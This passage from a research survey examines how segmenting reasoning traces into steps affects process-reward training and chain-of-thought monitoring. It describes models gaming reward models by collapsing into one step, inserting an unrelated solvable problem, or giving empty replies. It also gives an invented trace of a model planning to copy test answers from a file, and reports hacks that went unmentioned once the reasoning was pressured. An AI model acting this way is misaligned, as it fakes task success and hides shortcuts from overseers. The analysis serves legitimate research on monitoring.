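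credit = (r₁ − b) + (r₂ − b) + … + (rₙ − b) = R − nb

where R is the total reward. Suppose b is 0.1 and two solutions both have a total of 0.6. A solution with six steps gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while a solution with one step gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The model eventually wrote everything as a single, extremely long step, which left the PRM with no process to check.

The sign of b, the average step reward, determines whether the formula favours more or fewer steps. If b were negative, subtracting it would add a bonus for every step, so the formula would favour more steps.

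*ScalePRM* observed a collapse into one step with another reward, Global Step-Reward, which gives each of the K steps in a solution +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is not. The paper attributes the collapse to dilution, since a single correct step earns 1 while ten correct steps earn only 0.1 each. Dilution is only part of the reason, because the ten rewards still add up to 1 when the formula sums them from the first step. The formula also subtracts the average reward across all steps of all solutions in the group, once for every step.

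Suppose 16 solutions are entirely correct, 15 with ten steps each and one with a single step. The average reward over all 151 steps is 0.106. The one-step solution gets 1 − 0.106 = 0.894, while the first step of each ten-step solution gets 1 − 1.06 = −0.06. After division by the standard deviation, these become about 12.2 and −0.8. The formula therefore strongly reinforces the one-step solution and discourages the first step of each of the others.

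The PRM made this exploit even easier because it typically marked the first part of the single long step as correct, so the model could receive the reward despite later errors.

In their training method, PURE, Cheng and colleagues replaced the baseline with one that averages over tokens and divides by a fixed maximum length, so it is no longer multiplied by the number of steps. They also replaced the sum of future rewards with their minimum, which adding good steps cannot raise. Each step up to and including the worst one in the solution then receives the worst step's score as credit, and later steps receive zero.

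With these changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably for more than 200 updates and reached an average of 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training. With the sum, the average had fallen to about 30% by update 80.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score still gives a model an incentive to leave out risky steps, because removing a step can never lower the minimum. After about 270 updates, the model trained only on PRM scores began to give empty answers or replies such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's left-to-right design, which means its score for a harmless opening can't reflect whether a solution follows.

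PURE also uses a smooth approximation to the minimum, and a model could in principle inflate this approximation by adding high-scoring steps. It weights each score r by exp(−r/T), with T set to 0.1, so low scores count most. For scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 0.52, close to the true minimum of 0.5. With 20 more steps that score 0.9, it rises to 0.62, because the small weights of the added steps add up.

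### Changing the segmentation during training

In the experiments above, the model changed its steps in response to the reward. In *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept the reward fixed and varied the segmentation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images and text, with a task reward only for the final answer. The segmentation determined where a second model estimated the chance of success and which tokens shared the same credit.

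The experiment compared four ways of dividing responses into segments, using models trained on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems. The table also gives the scores before training and after training with ordinary GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit.

| Training | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.60 | 39.15 | 30.58 |
| GRPO, whole response | 51.58 | 45.86 | 44.80 |
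| Cuts at newlines | 41.60 | 46.09 | 42.13 |
| Steps that the model numbers | 41.60 | 48.10 | 42.77 |
| Cuts based on low-probability tokens | 44.43 | 44.97 | 41.62 |
| Cuts at high-entropy tokens | 52.75 | 47.30 | 45.81 |

Whether the method looks like an improvement depends on the choice of segmenter. It beats GRPO on all three benchmarks with high-entropy cuts, but loses to GRPO on Geo3K and MathVerse with any of the other segmentations. Two of those segmentations leave the model slightly worse on Geo3K than it was before training.

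Gao and colleagues conclude that credit should follow the steps of the reasoning, and that high-entropy tokens mark where those steps begin and end. This is hard to accept as stated because they cut at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, which makes the average segment a little over three tokens long, closer to a phrase than to a reasoning step. Their results may show that very short segments work well, or that these particular cuts do, but the comparison changes both the number of cuts and their positions. Random cuts at the same density would help separate the two explanations.

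The density of cuts also affects accuracy, which rose on the Geo3K test set as the share of tokens used for cuts increased from 10% to 30%, then declined. High-entropy cuts have their largest lead on this same test set, so some of that lead may come from tuning the share on it. On four broader benchmarks, with the share kept at 30% and no further tuning, high-entropy cuts averaged 72.4% and numbered steps 71.8%. Numbered steps also require a different prompt, so that comparison changes the text as well as the cuts.

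Segmentation can also affect training by imitation, where a model learns to reproduce existing traces. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, let the model read whole traces but trained it only on the segments they judged important. They cut the traces where a new paragraph opens with a marker such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". A method called integrated gradients then estimates how much each token raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer. For a segment of N tokens, they calculate

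strength = sum of absolute token effects / √N

consistency = |sum of token effects| / sum of absolute token effects

The method keeps the strongest segments until they account for 70% of total strength, then drops any with a consistency above 0.8. The rationale is that a segment with both positive and negative effects probably contains real reflection, while one whose effects all point the same way is often shallow.

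Their ablation compares training on selected segments with training on selected tokens, using the same token effects to choose both. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose the most likely token, its average accuracy was 44.8% after training on full traces, 46.1% after training on the 45% of tokens with the largest effects, and 46.9% after training on the strongest segments. Training on randomly chosen segments gave 45.1%, slightly better than full traces. With random sampling, accuracy was 50.8% for selected tokens and 51.4% for selected segments. Segments did better than tokens in both settings, but by less than a percentage point.

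The formulas make the selection depend on where the trace is cut. Suppose every token in a failed attempt has an effect of −1 and every token in an equally long correction has an effect of +1. If the attempt and correction form one segment, its consistency is 0, so the method can keep it. If they are split into two segments, each has a consistency of 1, and the method drops both. A cut at "Wait" often falls between an attempt and its correction, so the segmenter may separate the pairs that the consistency measure is meant to find.

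Splitting a segment also changes its strength score. If the segment's effects are evenly spread, each half has 71% of the original strength, and the two halves together have 141%. The passage then accounts for a larger share of the total strength, but each half ranks lower than the whole segment did.

### When is a reward safe from changes in the step count?

The total reward for a given text should not depend on how the text is divided into steps, and the training formula should not add or subtract a fixed amount for every step. A reward based on changes in the chance of success can meet both conditions, because the intermediate values cancel when the changes are added up. This works only if the method doesn't discount later rewards and applies its baseline once per solution.

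A simpler option is to let the PRM check every step but use only its final verdict as the reward, so the step count doesn't appear in the reward. *ScalePRM* tried this with a PRM that explains its judgement of each step. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the true answers.

Even a suitable formula for combining step scores can fail if the PRM's scores depend on layout or length, as Selective Advantage showed. Taking direct control of the step boundaries away from the model helps only partly, because a program that splits at blank lines or marker words still relies on text the model writes.

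Protecting against changes in step count does not prevent other kinds of cheating. When *ScalePRM* used the final verdict without strict rules on format, the model learned to add an unrelated problem it could solve. The PRM judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.

Rewarding correct final answers on some problems makes such cheating harder. When Cheng and colleagues did this for a tenth of their problems, the average score rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, without the late collapse into empty replies. In a later run with a different model, they doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. Long, highly repetitive solutions with correct answers began to earn rewards, and training then collapsed within five updates.

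## Does the unit change what a monitor catches?

A monitor also has to combine many scores into one verdict. If it does this badly, it misses misbehaviour or flags harmless traces, and both errors depend partly on the unit.

Take an invented trace from a model that must write a function to pass a test:

> The test compares my output with a saved file. That file is in the same folder. The function can open it and return whatever it contains.

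The model is planning to copy the expected answers instead of computing them. Each sentence looks ordinary on its own, because programmers often describe tests, locate files and write functions that read them. A monitor can detect the plan only by considering the sentences together.

According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), monitoring works only if the trace includes the incriminating reasoning, in a form the monitor can read, whenever a model succeeds at a misaligned action that requires reasoning. The trace above meets this condition, but a monitor that judged each sentence separately could still miss the plan.

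### Tokens, sentences and whole traces

A probe can score every token from the model's internal activity. This takes little extra compute, because the model already computes that activity as it writes. Each score applies to one token, but the activity at that token can carry information from all the earlier text. At the word "it", for example, a probe might detect that the model means the file with the answers, mentioned earlier. But single-token scores are noisy and can jump for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour.

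Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, combined sentence labels with token scores. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash label 52,473 sentences from four open models with 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern or giving harmful details. For each behaviour they averaged the model's activity over the tokens of each sentence and computed

direction = average over sentences with the behaviour − average over sentences without it

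To monitor a new trace, they measured how closely the activity at each token aligned with this direction. They tested how well the directions separated labelled sentences, but illustrated token-by-token detection with heatmaps for one harmful and one safe prompt. A direction that works on sentence averages may work less well on single tokens. The main results include no false-alarm rate for either sentences or tokens.

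Model judges usually read more text at once. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, to detect cheating on programming tasks. They found this could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A judge that reads a whole trace can connect distant sentences, but it may miss a brief clue.

People have trouble with whole traces too. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked seven computer science graduate students to read traces written in response to harmful requests and predict whether the model would refuse. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Based on interviews, they seemed to have relied on superficial cues such as trace length. One estimated that studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

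### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor flags a trace whenever it flags any unit, and it wrongly flags each harmless unit with probability 0.01. If these errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless trace with n units is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless units and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless trace is 9.6% for 10 units and 63.4% for 100. Cutting the same text into ten times as many units makes a false alarm more than six times as likely, unless the error rate per unit falls.

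A monitor's errors within a trace are rarely independent, because the sentences share a topic and a style. Suppose every harmless trace has 100 sentences, and one in 50 of these traces is about poisons. If the monitor wrongly flags half the sentences in the poison traces and none in the others, its error rate per sentence is 1%, but only 2% of harmless traces trigger a false alarm. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, one per trace, every harmless trace would trigger a false alarm.

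A threshold chosen to give a certain error rate per sentence therefore guarantees little about the error rate per trace. Developers can instead set the threshold per trace by running the monitor on many harmless traces, recording the highest unit score in each, and choosing the threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. This method accounts for the dependence between units, so developers don't have to model it.

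They would need to repeat the procedure whenever the segmenter or the typical trace length changes. If errors are independent, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless 50-sentence traces would flag 9.6% of harmless 500-sentence traces. A tenfold change in length is realistic, since Claude Fable 5.1's output grew elevenfold between its lowest and highest effort settings.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* when testing which steps of a trace affect the answer. Testing hundreds of steps separately produced many false positives. A standard correction controlled them but made the test miss more real effects, especially in long traces. Du and colleagues instead looked for lasting shifts in the whole series of steps and set the false-positive rate at 2% per series.

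### Maximum and mean pooling

A monitor that flags a trace when any one unit scores above a threshold uses maximum pooling, since the result depends only on the highest unit score. Mean pooling compares the average unit score with a threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers both, along with the last token's score, two kinds of weighted average, and the highest average over a sliding window of text.

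*SpecGuard* (2026) explains why the best unit depends on how the problem is spread across a trace. Its method detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by averaging scores over a window of queries. The same arithmetic applies to the units of a trace. If n scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their mean has standard deviation σ/√n. If every score shifts by Δ, the mean moves by Δ√n/σ of its own standard deviations. If only one score shifts, the mean moves by Δ/(σ√n) of them, so the signal gets weaker as n grows.

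The table shows the share of problem traces that each rule catches. It assumes that each trace has 100 sentences and that the scores of harmless sentences are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each rule has a threshold that flags 1% of harmless traces. The middle rule averages the scores in each block of ten sentences and uses the highest average.

| How the problem raises the scores | Highest sentence | Highest ten-sentence block | Mean of the trace |
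|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence by 4 | 61% | 4% | 3% |
| Ten neighbouring sentences by 1.5, all in one block | 13% | 95% | 20% |
| The same ten sentences, split evenly between two blocks | 13% | 42% | 20% |
| All 100 sentences by 0.5 | 6% | 49% | Over 99% |

Each rule is best for one kind of problem and poor for at least one other. The detection rate falls from 95% to 42% between the second and third rows, although the text and the number of blocks are the same, so the drop comes from where the block boundaries fall. A ten-sentence window that slides one sentence at a time would catch at least 85% of these cases wherever the ten sentences began, even with a stricter threshold to allow for the larger number of windows.

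These figures are based on the assumption that a block's score is the average of its sentences' scores. A model that reads the whole block could do much better, as with the plan to copy the test answers. It could also do worse if the harmless text distracts it.

*SpecGuard* recommends using a few window sizes at once, with small windows for isolated events and large ones for weak signals that recur. Each extra window adds chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be set for the combination of windows. Some probes avoid fixed windows. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes variants that use an exponential moving average, which gives the most weight to recent tokens and gradually less to earlier ones.

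In the heatmaps from Chacón Menke and colleagues, the direction for "flag prompt as harmful" was active during the first few tokens for the safe prompt and then faded. The same happened with other safe prompts, and the researchers suggest that the model may be screening the request. A monitor that used this signal to find harmful requests could raise many false alarms with maximum pooling, while mean pooling would dilute the early activity.

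### Judging a sentence alone or in context

The meaning of a sentence can depend on text outside it. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces in which open models at least partly complied with harmful requests. For example, it labels "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if the model goes on to help.

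Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned most of the labels after reading the prompt and the full trace. The monitors that Kakkar and colleagues tested against those labels treated each sentence independently. With only two labels, harmful and safe, the methods based on internal activity had F1 scores of roughly 0.70 to 0.85. With all 16 labels, they scored 0.25 to 0.50. (F1 here balances missed cases against wrong flags, and 1 is a perfect score.)

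The unit was a sentence throughout, so this drop comes from using finer labels rather than smaller pieces of text. A monitor can therefore distinguish harmful from safe sentences fairly well and still be poor at identifying what each sentence is doing. Kakkar and colleagues expect that monitors could do substantially better if they also used the earlier part of the trace. That would not fully solve the problem for a live monitor, because a sentence's label sometimes depends on sentences the model has not yet written.

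### A comparison of paragraphs with whole traces

None of these monitoring studies varies only the unit, though Chan and colleagues come closest. They used classifiers trained to recognise harmful text to predict whether a model's final response would be safe. Each classifier judged either the whole trace or its paragraphs. For paragraphs, one version predicted an unsafe response if any paragraph was judged harmful, and another if most were.

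The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. The scores measure how well each version identified the safe responses.

| Model that wrote the traces | Whole trace | Any paragraph | Majority of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 51.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 46.8 | 44.8 | 37.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 66.2 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 42.8 | 40.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52.2 | 52.4 | 49.9 |

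The pooling rule seems to matter more than the unit here. Switching from the whole trace to the any-paragraph rule never changed the score by more than 2 points. Keeping paragraphs as the unit but requiring a majority instead of any one lowered the score by as much as 7.1 points. However, the scores for s1.1-14B also varied by about 4 points between runs.

The results differ for the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well a monitor ranks traces across all thresholds. The any-paragraph rule beat the whole-trace version by 8.4 points for R1-Qwen-7B and 10.4 for R1-Llama-8B, but it was slightly worse for the three s1.1 models. For the two R1 models, paragraphs may have provided better information that was lost at the chosen threshold.

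The traces were also short, limited to 500 tokens. For s1.1-7B, the any-paragraph and majority rules had identical scores on all three sets of requests. This could happen if most traces had only one paragraph, and the comparison would then hardly test whether the unit matters. The differences could be much larger in traces of several thousand tokens.

Similar average scores can also hide different verdicts on individual traces. In a study of numerical noise, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that overall accuracy understated the changes in probes' verdicts by a factor of two to nine. Two versions that both have an F1 score of 52 might therefore catch quite different traces.

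The best monitor in the study by Chan and colleagues was a probe on the model's activations at the last token of a sentence. It scored 69.1 for s1.1-7B on StrongReject, about 17 points above the best text-based monitor. This doesn't show that a single token is a better unit than a paragraph, because the probe also had different input from the text classifiers and was trained on examples of the exact task. The classifiers were trained only to recognise harmful text.

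### How long a live monitor has to wait

A monitor that scores complete units can respond only when a unit ends. The DeepSeek-R1 traces described earlier average 2,773 tokens and 124 sentences. If a problem begins at a random point in such a trace and all sentences have the same length, a sentence monitor can respond about 11 tokens later on average, compared with nearly 1,400 tokens for a monitor of the whole trace.

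The delay matters less if the system withholds the answer until the monitor finishes, and more if the model acts during its reasoning or if the aim is to stop harmful text before the model writes much of it.

Warning signs may not come early enough to make up for a long unit. Kakkar and colleagues found that in 70% of the traces that began to carry out the harmful task, the five sentences before the trace first did so contained neither a safety concern nor an attempt to justify helping. A monitor that relies on such signs would often get no warning, at least within those five sentences.

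A monitor that judges a trace early also has less evidence to use. Chan and colleagues tested their probe on partial traces from s1.1-7B, with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, to predict the safety of a response that the model would write 50 sentences later. Probes trained for this task had F1 scores of 35 to 40 when given at most five sentences, and about 50 to 60 when given 30 to 40 sentences. They estimate that reliable prediction requires about half the trace.

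A monitor that scores small units can still delay its decision. A probe can update its score after every sentence and raise an alarm only when the evidence is strong enough, whereas a monitor that scores the whole trace can raise one only after the trace is finished.

### Can readers tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues tested how well models can find the steps in a trace that determined its answer. They treated each paragraph as a step and had the model that wrote the trace continue from each one 50 times. A step counted as consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points.

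Two steps from one geometry solution show why this is hard to judge from the text. Both begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest the model has made an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of the steps from their main model, Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, were consequential. Du and colleagues asked four models of different sizes to rate the importance of each step. The best of them did better than chance, but its score was still only a ninth of the estimated ceiling, which allows for noise in the measured importance. They then trained the same four models to predict importance and checked the 0.5% of steps that each trained model rated highest:

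| Solutions | Consequential steps among the top 0.5% | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect final answer | 55% to 60% | About 61% |
| Correct final answer | 8% to 16% | 72% |

The trained models did well on incorrect solutions, perhaps partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the wrong answer. The text helped them much less on correct solutions.

The readers in this experiment were all models, so people might do better or worse. Du and colleagues also split the traces only by paragraph, so the ratings might match importance better or worse with a different split.

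A monitor can detect a written plan to cheat without determining whether that sentence changed the outcome, so the results do not mean that monitors miss misbehaviour equally often. But a monitor that reads only the steps another model rates as important could easily skip the decisive ones.

### Counting words or counting shortcuts

The result of monitoring also depends on which event the researchers count. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training put pressure on the written reasoning. The report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives three measures of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly:

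- The frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%.
- Features of solutions that are associated with hacking rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who counted only the terms would conclude that hacking had become much rarer. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the terms to decline.

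The word count also exaggerates how far open discussion of hacks declined. Suppose the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, so that 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the trace would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, or by 10%, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. The model could have used far fewer hacking terms per trace and still mentioned most of its hacks at least once. A monitor that needs only one mention would still have caught far more hacks than the 61% fall in the word count suggests, but it would have missed about four times as many as before.

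## How should a study choose its unit and report robustness to it?

A researcher can divide a trace into units by its layout, its meaning or the model's probabilities. The researcher can also work without fixed units or choose a new unit for each research question. Choosing a unit for each question is the easiest approach to defend, as long as the researcher chooses before seeing the results and then tests whether other units change them.

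### Five positions on the right unit

Anyone can locate a natural unit, such as the paragraph, exactly and without judging what the text means, but the same layout rule can suit one model and fail on another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) prompted four models to put each reasoning step on its own line, then split the traces at blank lines. Mistral-7B followed the instruction literally and used single line breaks, so its median trace had 2 units under the blank-line rule and 8 under a rule that splits at every newline. Qwen2.5-7B did insert blank lines, but its median trace still had only 7 units under the blank-line rule, compared with 25 under the newline rule.

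Semantic steps fit the claims that researchers usually want to make. A study that compares plans with calculations needs units that each contain a plan or a calculation, because half a calculation is hard to label. Xiong and colleagues' segmentation rules start a new chunk whenever the purpose changes, for example from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. But careful researchers can define a purpose differently. Those rules treat setting up an equation as a separate purpose, while *SHAPE of Thinking* merges a plan with its execution.

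A semantic rule can also determine a finding in advance. *SHAPE of Thinking* starts a new unit only when the strategy changes, so neighbouring units will almost always differ in strategy, whatever the model does. That difference can't show that models rarely use the same strategy twice in a row.

Some researchers want to set segment boundaries using the model's own behaviour. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* suggests that the model's confidence tends to drop at the start of a new segment because the segment can begin in many ways. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) call keyword rules anthropomorphic because a cut that looks sensible to a human reader may not suit the algorithm that uses it, which in their case divides the reward for a correct answer among the segments of a trace.

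They also describe the main weakness of entropy cuts, which they call the trap of synonyms. Suppose the next word could be "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Therefore", each with a probability of 25%, and the same calculation follows in every case. The entropy is 1.39. Now suppose the model includes the picture's frame with a probability of 90% and otherwise leaves it out. This choice changes the answer, but its entropy is only 0.33. A segmenter that cuts where entropy is high would cut at the synonyms first.

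One compromise is to split the trace at generic markers such as newlines, then repeatedly merge the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until a chosen number remains. This keeps the cuts at visible breaks in the text, but the researcher still decides how many there are. A choice between synonyms at the start of a line could also raise the entropy enough to preserve a cut that should be removed.

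The fourth position is to use no fixed units, measure something at every token and report the whole curve. This discards nothing, and anyone can later average the values over any unit. One objection is that it takes too much compute. Ielanskyi and colleagues rejected token-level scoring for their own method because each trace would need thousands of evaluations. Estimating the chance of success by resampling takes far more compute. It took them 100 GPU-hours for 30 AIME 2025 questions, with at most 40 segments each. A trace of 4,000 tokens has 100 times as many places to measure as one with 40 segments, so the same job could take around 10,000 GPU-hours. The other objection is that many things researchers study, such as errors and plans, don't exist at single tokens. Averaging the curve over a window to find them reintroduces a unit, because someone has to choose the window's width.

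The fifth position is that the unit should depend on the question. Mennis makes a similar case for maps, where comparing several scales can show which one a process operates at. But this freedom also lets a researcher try several units and then justify the one with the best result. The incentive to do so is strong, since in the comparisons by *ICE* and Young, a faithfulness score could change by tens of points with the unit or the classifier. Researchers can remove most of this risk by committing to a unit in advance and reporting results for the alternatives.

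### The claim and its unit

The first step is to write down the claim and the unit that fits it.

| Claim | Unit that fits |
|---|---|
| The trace admits that a hint influenced the answer | The whole trace |
| Plans affect the final answer more than calculations do | A piece that holds one plan or one calculation |
| A live monitor would catch a plan to cheat before the model acts | Whatever unit the monitor scores |
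| The model is less certain just after it writes "Wait" | The token |

The claim should also include what would count as failure. Suppose a study claims that doubt is more common in incorrect traces than in correct ones. It marks a paragraph as doubtful if any part expresses doubt, then compares the share of doubtful paragraphs in the two groups. Before the analysis, the researchers write that the claim fails if the difference changes sign under any reasonable unit.

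### Fixing the segmenter in advance

A study should then fix its segmenter before seeing any results. Cochran did this in August 2026 by publicly registering the analysis plan before the main experiment, a reproduction of an earlier finding. The finding was that traces are more likely to be correct if the entropy of the model's final answers never rises from one step to the next. To measure this entropy, the researcher has the model write five continuations at the end of each step and calculates the entropy of their final answers.

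The finding held up. For Qwen2.5-7B, these traces were more accurate than the others by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, compared with 11.5 and 33.3 in the original study. The original study split its traces mainly at labels such as "Step 1:", so the finding seems to hold with a different segmenter, although six other settings also changed.

However, registration couldn't fix the mismatch between the prompt and the blank-line rule. The analysis had to exclude 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems because they had fewer than two usable steps, compared with at most 1.7% for the other three models. Short sequences also have fewer chances to contain a rise in entropy, which partly explains why entropy never rose in 69% of Mistral's traces, compared with 56% of Qwen's. Cochran calls the mismatch a defect and planned a check with other segmentation rules but had not run it.

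A small pilot would have revealed the problem. Researchers can run two or three segmenters on a few dozen traces from each model, compare the number of units and read some of the output. If one segmenter produces four times as many units as another for one model, they need to understand why before choosing either. They should then leave the pilot traces out of the main analysis.

### Finer and coarser units

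The researchers then repeat the main analysis with a finer unit and a coarser one. The comparison is easiest to interpret if the units nest, meaning that each larger unit consists of whole smaller ones. For the doubt study, the finer unit could be sentences and the coarser unit could be pairs of neighbouring paragraphs.

Pairs are worth forming twice. The first version joins paragraphs 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on. The second leaves paragraph 1 by itself and joins 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. The two versions have almost the same number of units but no boundaries in common, so any large difference between their results is a boundary effect.

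Coders can save work by marking the exact words that express doubt. A program can then find the units that contain those words under any segmentation. If the coders label whole paragraphs instead, they have to label the traces again to analyze sentences.

### Matched random cuts

Switching from paragraphs to pairs changes both the number of units and the places where they begin and end. Random cuts make it possible to separate the two effects. For each trace, the program:

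1. lists the lengths of its units in sentences;
2. shuffles the list;
3. lays out the lengths in the new order to get new cuts;
4. repeats this a few hundred times and recalculates the result each time.

A trace with paragraphs of 1, 3, 2 and 4 sentences has cuts after sentences 1, 4 and 6. Shuffling the lengths to 3, 4, 1 and 2 moves the cuts to after sentences 3, 7 and 8. The number of units and their lengths stay the same, but the cuts no longer follow the model's layout. Lengths are counted in sentences because random cuts in the middle of a sentence could make the shuffled units look worse for an unrelated reason. If all the units in a trace have the same length, shuffling changes nothing, so the program should instead move the first cut by a random number of sentences.

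Suppose the share of doubtful units is higher in incorrect traces than in correct ones, by 4.6 points with paragraphs and by 7.0 points with pairs. The average gap is 5.2 points with random cuts matched to the paragraphs and 7.8 points with random cuts matched to the pairs.

- The scale effect is the difference between the two random versions, 7.8 − 5.2 = 2.6 points. Neither version follows the layout of the text, so they differ only in the number and length of their units.
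- The boundary effect is −0.6 points for paragraphs (4.6 − 5.2) and −0.8 points for pairs (7.0 − 7.8). In each case the number and lengths match, so only the positions of the cuts differ.

The 2.4-point change from paragraphs to pairs is the sum of a scale effect of 2.6 and a change of −0.2 in the boundary effect, so almost all of it comes from using fewer, larger units. The boundary effects are negative because models often express doubt in several sentences of one paragraph, and random cuts spread those sentences over more units.

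Matched cuts show that the position of the boundaries matters, but not whether the original boundaries are good. A result that disappears with random cuts may depend on units that follow the reasoning, or on a quirk of how the model lays out its text. Researchers have to read some of the affected traces to find out which.

*EntroCoT* provides a rare test of random cuts in reasoning traces and shows why length matters. It estimates the chance of a correct answer at each cut and keeps a trace for training only if that chance never falls. The paper compares high-entropy cuts that are far apart with two random alternatives. The first places cuts anywhere in the trace, while the second uses entropy to decide how many cuts each third of the trace gets and then places them at random within that third. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training.

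| Model and training data | Random cuts | Random within each third | High-entropy cuts, far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 24.6 | 25.5 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 33.1 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 25.3 | 25.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 40.7 | 39.2 | 46.1 |

The full method beats random cuts by 2 to 5 points, but some of that gain could come from the spacing of its cuts rather than from entropy. The full method cuts at high-entropy tokens and also spreads its cuts out, while random cuts can bunch together and leave long stretches of the trace untested. Random cuts with matched lengths would test this. The training sets also differed in size. On NuminaMath, random cuts kept 515,000 examples and the full method kept 480,000.

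### Why 6,000 units are not 6,000 observations

Units from the same trace tend to resemble each other. A model that is confused by a problem may express doubt in many paragraphs of its trace, while an easy problem may produce none. Each extra unit from the same trace therefore adds less information than a unit from a new one. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

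Here m is the number of units per trace, and ρ is the correlation between two units from the same trace. If ρ is 0, the units are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all units in a trace are alike and the design effect is m.

For 100 traces of 60 units each, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9. The 6,000 units carry about as much information as 870 independent ones (6,000/6.9). Margins of error are about 2.6 times (√6.9) as wide as they would be if all the units were independent.

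Accounting for the design effect can change whether a study finds a difference. Suppose the doubt study has 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces, with doubt in 16.0% of the paragraphs in correct traces and 20.6% of those in incorrect ones. If the researchers treat the paragraphs as independent, the gap is 4.6 points with a margin of error of 2.0 points, which looks convincing. Once they account for the design effect, the margin grows to 5.1 points, and the true gap could easily be zero.

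Splitting traces into smaller units barely improves precision. Using 120 units per trace instead of 60 raises the design effect to 12.9 if ρ stays at 0.1, so the 12,000 units give about as much precision as 930 independent ones. However small the units become, this effective sample size can't exceed the number of traces divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. Adding traces helps much more, and with 400 traces of 60 units, the margin of error falls to about 2.6 points.

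The formula assumes that all traces have the same number of units and that any two units in a trace are equally similar. Real traces vary in length, and neighbouring paragraphs are usually more alike than distant ones. Resampling whole traces avoids both assumptions. A program draws 400 traces at random, with replacement, from the original 400, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every unit of the traces it draws and recalculates the result. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

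If the model wrote several traces per problem, the program should draw whole problems, because traces of the same problem are also related. Cochran resampled problems this way but had only one model run for each. Cochran notes that such intervals reflect variation between problems, but not how much a second run would change the result.

The program should use the same draws for every segmentation so that it can directly calculate an interval for the difference between the paragraph and sentence results. That interval is often narrower than you would expect from comparing the two separate intervals, because both results come from the same traces.

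### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

The unit is one of many choices in an analysis, and psychologists have ways to show how such choices affect a result. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis for every reasonable way of preparing the data. They applied it to published research on whether women's religiosity depends on fertility and relationship status. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whether a woman who was dating counted as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. found 120 reasonable combinations for the first of the two experiments. The published combination gave a statistically significant result (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations did.

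They also point out that preregistration doesn't solve this problem. It stops researchers from choosing a combination because of its result, but readers still see the result of only one combination. Cochran's registered blank-line rule is an example.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a related method. Researchers first list all reasonable versions of the analysis, called specifications. They then plot the estimates in order of size and mark below each one the choices that produced it. Finally, they test whether the curve as a whole could have arisen by chance.

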